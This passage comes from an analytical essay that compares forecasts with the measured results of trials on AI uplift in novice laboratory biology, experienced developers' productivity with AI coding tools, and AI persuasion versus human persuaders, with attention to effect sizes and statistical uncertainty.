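A forecast of no uplift would have missed by only 1.4 points. Chance may have helped that forecast, but the panel would have overestimated the gain even if models truly raised completion by 42%. That would be a gain of about 3 points, a fifth of what the medians implied. Forecasters of the government nudge trials also expected effects several times larger than the real ones.

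Parry and colleagues found the superforecasters most accurate and the virologists least accurate. This ranking mainly reflects their forecasts for the internet-only group. The superforecasters' and virologists' medians implied similar gains in percentage points, and the virologists' implied ratio, 1.3, was closer to the trial's pooled estimate than the superforecasters' 2.0. These comparisons are approximate because the difference between two medians may not match the gain a typical forecaster expected.

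The differences between the groups may also be due to chance. The virologists' forecasts did not differ significantly from everyone else's (p = 0.18 for the internet-only group and 0.065 for the group with models), and the superforecasters' did not differ significantly from the experts'. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the order of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time, which leaves considerable doubt about the order. All 77 people were predicting the same trial, so a single surprise, such as the difficulty of DNA assembly, could have affected all their scores.

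### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The study had 57 participants. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the group with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

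The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The success rate rose by a factor of about three and a half. The odds ratio for the laboratory trial's main outcome is 0.78, so the computer-based odds ratio is 5.3 times as high, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.3 to 22. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain because few participants in the trial completed the main outcome. Both papers appeared in February 2026, so this compares two kinds of evaluation rather than testing a forecast from one to the other.

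One difference is that a model could often do the computer-based tasks without a person. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using models. A novice could therefore score higher by submitting the model's answer. A participant in the laboratory trial had to use the answer to do physical work over several days, with many chances to make a mistake.

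The quality of the other available help also matters. Models gave no advantage on only one set, a long virology design task on which people scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Both groups had received the main scientific paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed much of the need for a model to find information. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The virology design task is only weak support for this explanation, because an accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected it.

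Incorrect advice from the models was an obstacle in the laboratory, as well as manual skill. Hong and colleagues analysed chat transcripts and found that models often gave useful instructions for growing cells but recommended incorrect sequences and materials for DNA assembly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a later analysis of the transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also found frequent incorrect advice. Better advice could therefore have helped some participants even if their practical skills had stayed the same.

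Participants may also have failed to get the best answers from the models. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, neither the number of uploaded images nor the amount of model use predicted success at growing cells, so persuading novices to use the models more might not have changed the result.

The computer-based study's estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. The same ten people answered the questions for six of the eight task sets, alternating between working with and without models, and some participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. These problems limit how well the 4.16 would generalise to other novices. The basic reason to expect a smaller effect in the laboratory still holds, because participants there had to do practical work after finding a correct answer,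 while a correct answer completed the computer-based tasks.

### Newer models and a possible repeat

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of models' advice had improved since mid-2025. In one example, a 2026 model recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method after a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The old trial is therefore a less reliable guide to current models, particularly for the task on which the designers' forecast was furthest off. But nobody knows how many more novices would have finished with the better advice.

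Newer benchmarks also do not measure whether novices can carry out laboratory work. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data in 100 routine tasks, which covers some of the ambiguity of real laboratory work.

Human trials are slow by comparison. According to the METR post, four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, which a four-person team had spent more than a year setting up. The post recommends running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, so the shortage of experienced staff may be a greater obstacle than money.

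The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 65 of the original 77 forecasters again after they learned the 2025 result. They expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. This narrow range shows that the forecasters agreed closely, but it doesn't show how precisely they could predict a result. Even if the true rate were 7%, a group of 77 participants with models would usually produce anywhere from two to nine completions.

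A repeat of the same size could therefore show that the 7% forecast was much too low, but could hardly distinguish 7% from 11%. Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to suppose that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. With that result, the panel's median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A 25% success rate would mean about 19 completions instead of four, a difference even this small trial could detect.

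## Software work and persuasion: earlier trials against later ones

Programming has a longer series of human trials than laboratory biology, so we can compare the average of the early ones with later results. That average greatly overestimated the result of a 2025 trial with experienced developers, just as forecasts had overestimated the result of the biology trial. In persuasion, the error was in the opposite direction. A 2025 meta-analysis found no average difference between language models and people, but experiments that began a few months after its search ended found a clear advantage for AI.

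### The software trials in order

The best-known early trial tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked recruited developers to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that the trial had 95 participants. It also describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which Copilot users completed tasks 42% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite another early company trial that found a 21% speed-up.

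Larger experiments then measured everyday work. In field experiments with 4,867 company developers, Cui and colleagues found that AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. If working hours stayed the same, each task took about 21% less time on average (1 / 1.26 = 0.79).

Becker and colleagues at METR ran a much smaller trial with 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

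Hardly anyone had expected this. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. The 34 economists surveyed predicted savings of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers' main mistake was about the AI, because they knew their own work fairly well. Their predictions of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

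In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out whole tasks. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. The table lists the main trials in order, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

| Trial | Developers | Main tools | Outcome | Effect of AI |
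|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 | GitHub Copilot | Time on one set task | 56% less time |
| Company experiments | 4,867 | GitHub Copilot | Number of tasks completed | 26% more tasks |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 | Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Time on developers' own tasks | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR follow-up, returning developers | 10 | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Time on developers' own tasks | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
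| METR follow-up, new developers | 47 | Late-2025 tools, including agents | Time on developers' own tasks | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

METR describes the last two results as speed-ups of −18% and −4%, where a negative number means less time. This notation is easy to misread. In the follow-up, the original group's estimate moved from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that it was essentially unchanged.

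The follow-up also had serious selection problems. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took. METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI because it missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown.

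### What the earlier trials would have predicted

Each forecast below is the average of the earlier results, expressed as time ratios on a log scale. Each result counts equally because the outcomes are too different for precise weights. The averages include the ANZ Bank experiment and the 21% company result, with the 26% rise in completed tasks treated as a 21% saving in time.

| Target | Results in the pool | Forecast | Actual result |
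|---|---|---|---|
| Company experiments | 1 | 56% less time | About 21% less |
| METR's 2025 trial | 4 | 37% less time | 19% more |
| METR's follow-up | 5 | 28% less time | 6% less |

The last figure combines the follow-up's two groups, weighted by precision. Its confidence interval runs from 17% less time to 5% more.

The forecast for the 2025 trial was almost the same as the experts' predictions, but AI slowed the work down instead of speeding it up. The four earlier results varied so much that a prediction interval would have run from 77% less time to 72% more. That interval includes the slowdown, but it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to use AI.

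Persistence would have predicted 19% more time for the follow-up, and the five-trial average predicted 28% less. The actual result was about halfway between them. If METR is right that its follow-up underestimates the benefit, the average was the better forecast.

In medicine, a large trial tends to find less benefit than the small ones before it, but in software a trial with 16 developers contradicted earlier experiments with thousands. More participants in the company experiments would have made the 26% figure more precise, but would not have shown anything about experts working on code they knew well. The small trial's result was only just statistically significant, so it may overstate the slowdown (the winner's curse). However, the earlier results varied so much that combining them with this one would only reduce the estimate from 19% more time to about 15%.

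*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The average effect was g = 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58), where g is the standardised difference d corrected for small samples. The between-study variance (τ²) of 0.22 implies a prediction interval from −0.71 to 1.37 and a negative true effect in about a quarter of comparable settings.

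The meta-analysis's literature search ran until December 2025, after the first METR trial, so its results can be used to forecast only the follow-up. The most useful forecast comes from dividing the results by setting. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were not significantly different from zero. A forecast based on the open-source average would have been almost no effect, which fits the 4% saving among METR's new recruits. But if selection hid much of the real benefit, the forecast was accurate partly because of a flaw in the trial.

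### Tools, developers and measures

The developers in METR's first trial had newer models than the developers in the Copilot experiments, so better tools can't explain why the early speed-ups gave way to a slowdown in 2025, though they may help explain the recovery afterwards. The ratio of time with AI to time without it was 1.19 for the original group and 0.82 for the developers who returned, a drop of 31%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the confidence interval for that drop runs from 5% to 50%.

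However, only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and by then they had more practice with AI and worked on different tasks. The selection problems probably hid some of the later benefit, so they are unlikely to have caused the improvement, but they make its size very uncertain.

Maier and colleagues found no sign that the benefit was growing. When they added studies to their average in order of publication from 2022 to 2025, it settled at about 0.33. They suggest that a model's raw capability may not be the main reason for productivity gains. But the stable average is weak evidence that better tools have no effect, because recent studies have little influence on a cumulative average, and a shift from laboratory tasks to real projects could have offset improvements in the models.

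The developers and their projects seem to explain much of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code, and AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew better. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up AI code. The web server in the early Copilot trial was a small, self-contained job that probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. The same assistant could speed up a job like that and slow down experienced developers on large projects they know well.

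The choice of outcome measure can also reverse a conclusion. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, saved changes (*commits*) or proposed changes sent for review (*pull requests*), and found increases of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise these counts even when developers get no more work done, for example by writing longer code or leading developers to split a change into several parts.

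Measuring lines of code per hour would have misleadingly made the same trial look like a clear success for AI. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code with AI for each hour they had forecast a task would take. Because tasks with AI also took 19% longer, this amounts to about 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 / 1.19 = 1.24).

More data on output would not solve this problem. *Vibe Coding* describes automatically collected data from 22,000 developers in May 2026, in which individual gains had persisted but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. An average that mixes completion times with counts of code or tasks therefore can't reliably predict how much useful software a company will produce.

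### The persuasion forecast

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was g = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where a positive value favours AI. An earlier version, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and had an average of 0.01.

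The results varied more than chance would explain, with an I² of 76%. If each study split its participants equally between AI and human persuaders, the I² and sample sizes imply a τ of about 0.10 and a 95% prediction interval of about −0.21 to 0.26. A new study could plausibly find a modest advantage for either AI or human persuaders.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger target for prediction. Its four preregistered experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in an online panel rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI.

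The human persuaders ranged from ordinary panel members to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for another eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

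To compare these results with the forecast, we have to divide each difference by the standard deviation of people's scores, which the paper's main results don't include. The last column shows how small that standard deviation would have to be for the result to fall above the prediction interval.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in points (95% interval) | Above the forecast interval if the standard deviation is |
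|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel members | 132 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | Below about 32 |
| Best panel members from a tournament | 87 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | Below about 22 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | Below about 23 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | Below about 18 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | Below about 16 |
| Professional canvassers, donations | 18 | 14.7 (11.3 to 18.1) | Any possible value |

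The donation result is outside the interval whatever the standard deviation was. Donations ran from 0% to 100% of the bonus, so their standard deviation can't have been much above 50 points, and a lead of 14.7 points is a g of at least 0.29. Whether the attitude results fall outside depends on their standard deviation, which is unknown. If it was 25 points, for example, only the lead over random panel members (a g of 0.33) would fall outside. That failure would matter because at least two of the pooled studies also used ordinary online workers as persuaders.

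The forecast average was therefore clearly too low for these experiments, but the prediction interval may have been adequate for most of the attitude results. These results are not independent tests of the forecast, because the experiments shared a platform, a research team and many of the same AI conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised donations by 21.3 points and the canvassers by 6.6. This ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point difference because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

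The error also depends on when researchers measure the outcome. In September 2026 the team contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. Among respondents from the attitude experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), which is a g of 0.06 if the standard deviation is 25. The average of nearly zero that poorly forecast the immediate difference would have been a good forecast of the lasting one.

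### Why the persuasion average was too low

AI's lead over the elite debaters was only a little more than half its lead over ordinary panel members. Using stronger opponents therefore brought the later results closer to the forecast, so the choice of human opponents doesn't explain the error.

The switch from single messages to conversations explains the gap better, but it can't explain all of it. Five of the 12 pooled comparisons, with 56% of the participants, already used conversations. In the meta-analysis, format alone made no significant difference. When Hölbling and colleagues considered format, topic and model together, conversations had a g about 0.49 higher than single messages. But this analysis estimated five such differences from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. Its coefficients predict a g of −0.02 for a political conversation with a Claude model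 and 0.22 for one with a GPT-4 model. So knowing that the next study would use conversations wouldn't have been enough to predict AI's advantage.

The length and speed of the AI's replies clearly affected its lead over the coached debaters. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the team limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

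By the same estimates, AI with these limits would still have led the random panel members by about 5 points. Speed and length therefore explain its advantage over the best human persuaders much better than its advantage over ordinary ones.

Newer models probably account for some of the remaining gap. The pooled studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the later experiments included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was consistently the most persuasive model tested. But the prompts also differed, so better instructions may explain part of the newer models' advantage. In the attitude experiments, the team told every model to rely on information, a strategy that earlier research had found most effective.

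A single short message may also limit how much a better model can use its abilities. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared messages by 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. Each participant in the AI group read one message of 150 to 250 words, and the gains in persuasion shrank as models got larger. The most likely explanation for the new results is a combination of newer models, better prompts and long conversational replies. To separate their effects, researchers would need to test old and new models with the same prompts, limits and opponents.

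The meta-analysis came out in December 2025, but its search ended in May, which made the change harder to anticipate. A forecaster relying on it alone would have missed two large studies, published late that year in *Nature* and *Science*, in which conversations with AI shifted people's political views (Stafford, 2025, *Language models are persuasive*).

### Errors in opposite directions

Selective publication can't explain why the persuasion average was too low. The meta-analysis showed signs of a small-study effect, but the unusual result came from a small study that strongly favoured AI. Correcting for the effect would have lowered the average and made the forecast worse. But in software, shrinking the early speed-ups towards zero would have improved the forecast for METR's 2025 trial.

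Unlike a drug, an AI tool keeps changing, so an average of past trials can be too low if the next study uses a better model. The average can also be too high if the early studies used easy tasks. Both errors can affect the same forecast, and knowing the size of one doesn't help estimate the size of the other.

Sorting earlier results by date can give some warning of how later ones will differ. In the persuasion meta-analysis, studies from 2021 and 2022 tended to find AI somewhat less persuasive than people, and adding later studies moved the average towards a slight AI advantage. Extending that trend would have predicted the right direction. But Hölbling and colleagues caution that the trend may reflect a move towards conversations and personalised messages, so a forecaster would also have needed to guess how the next researchers would use the models.
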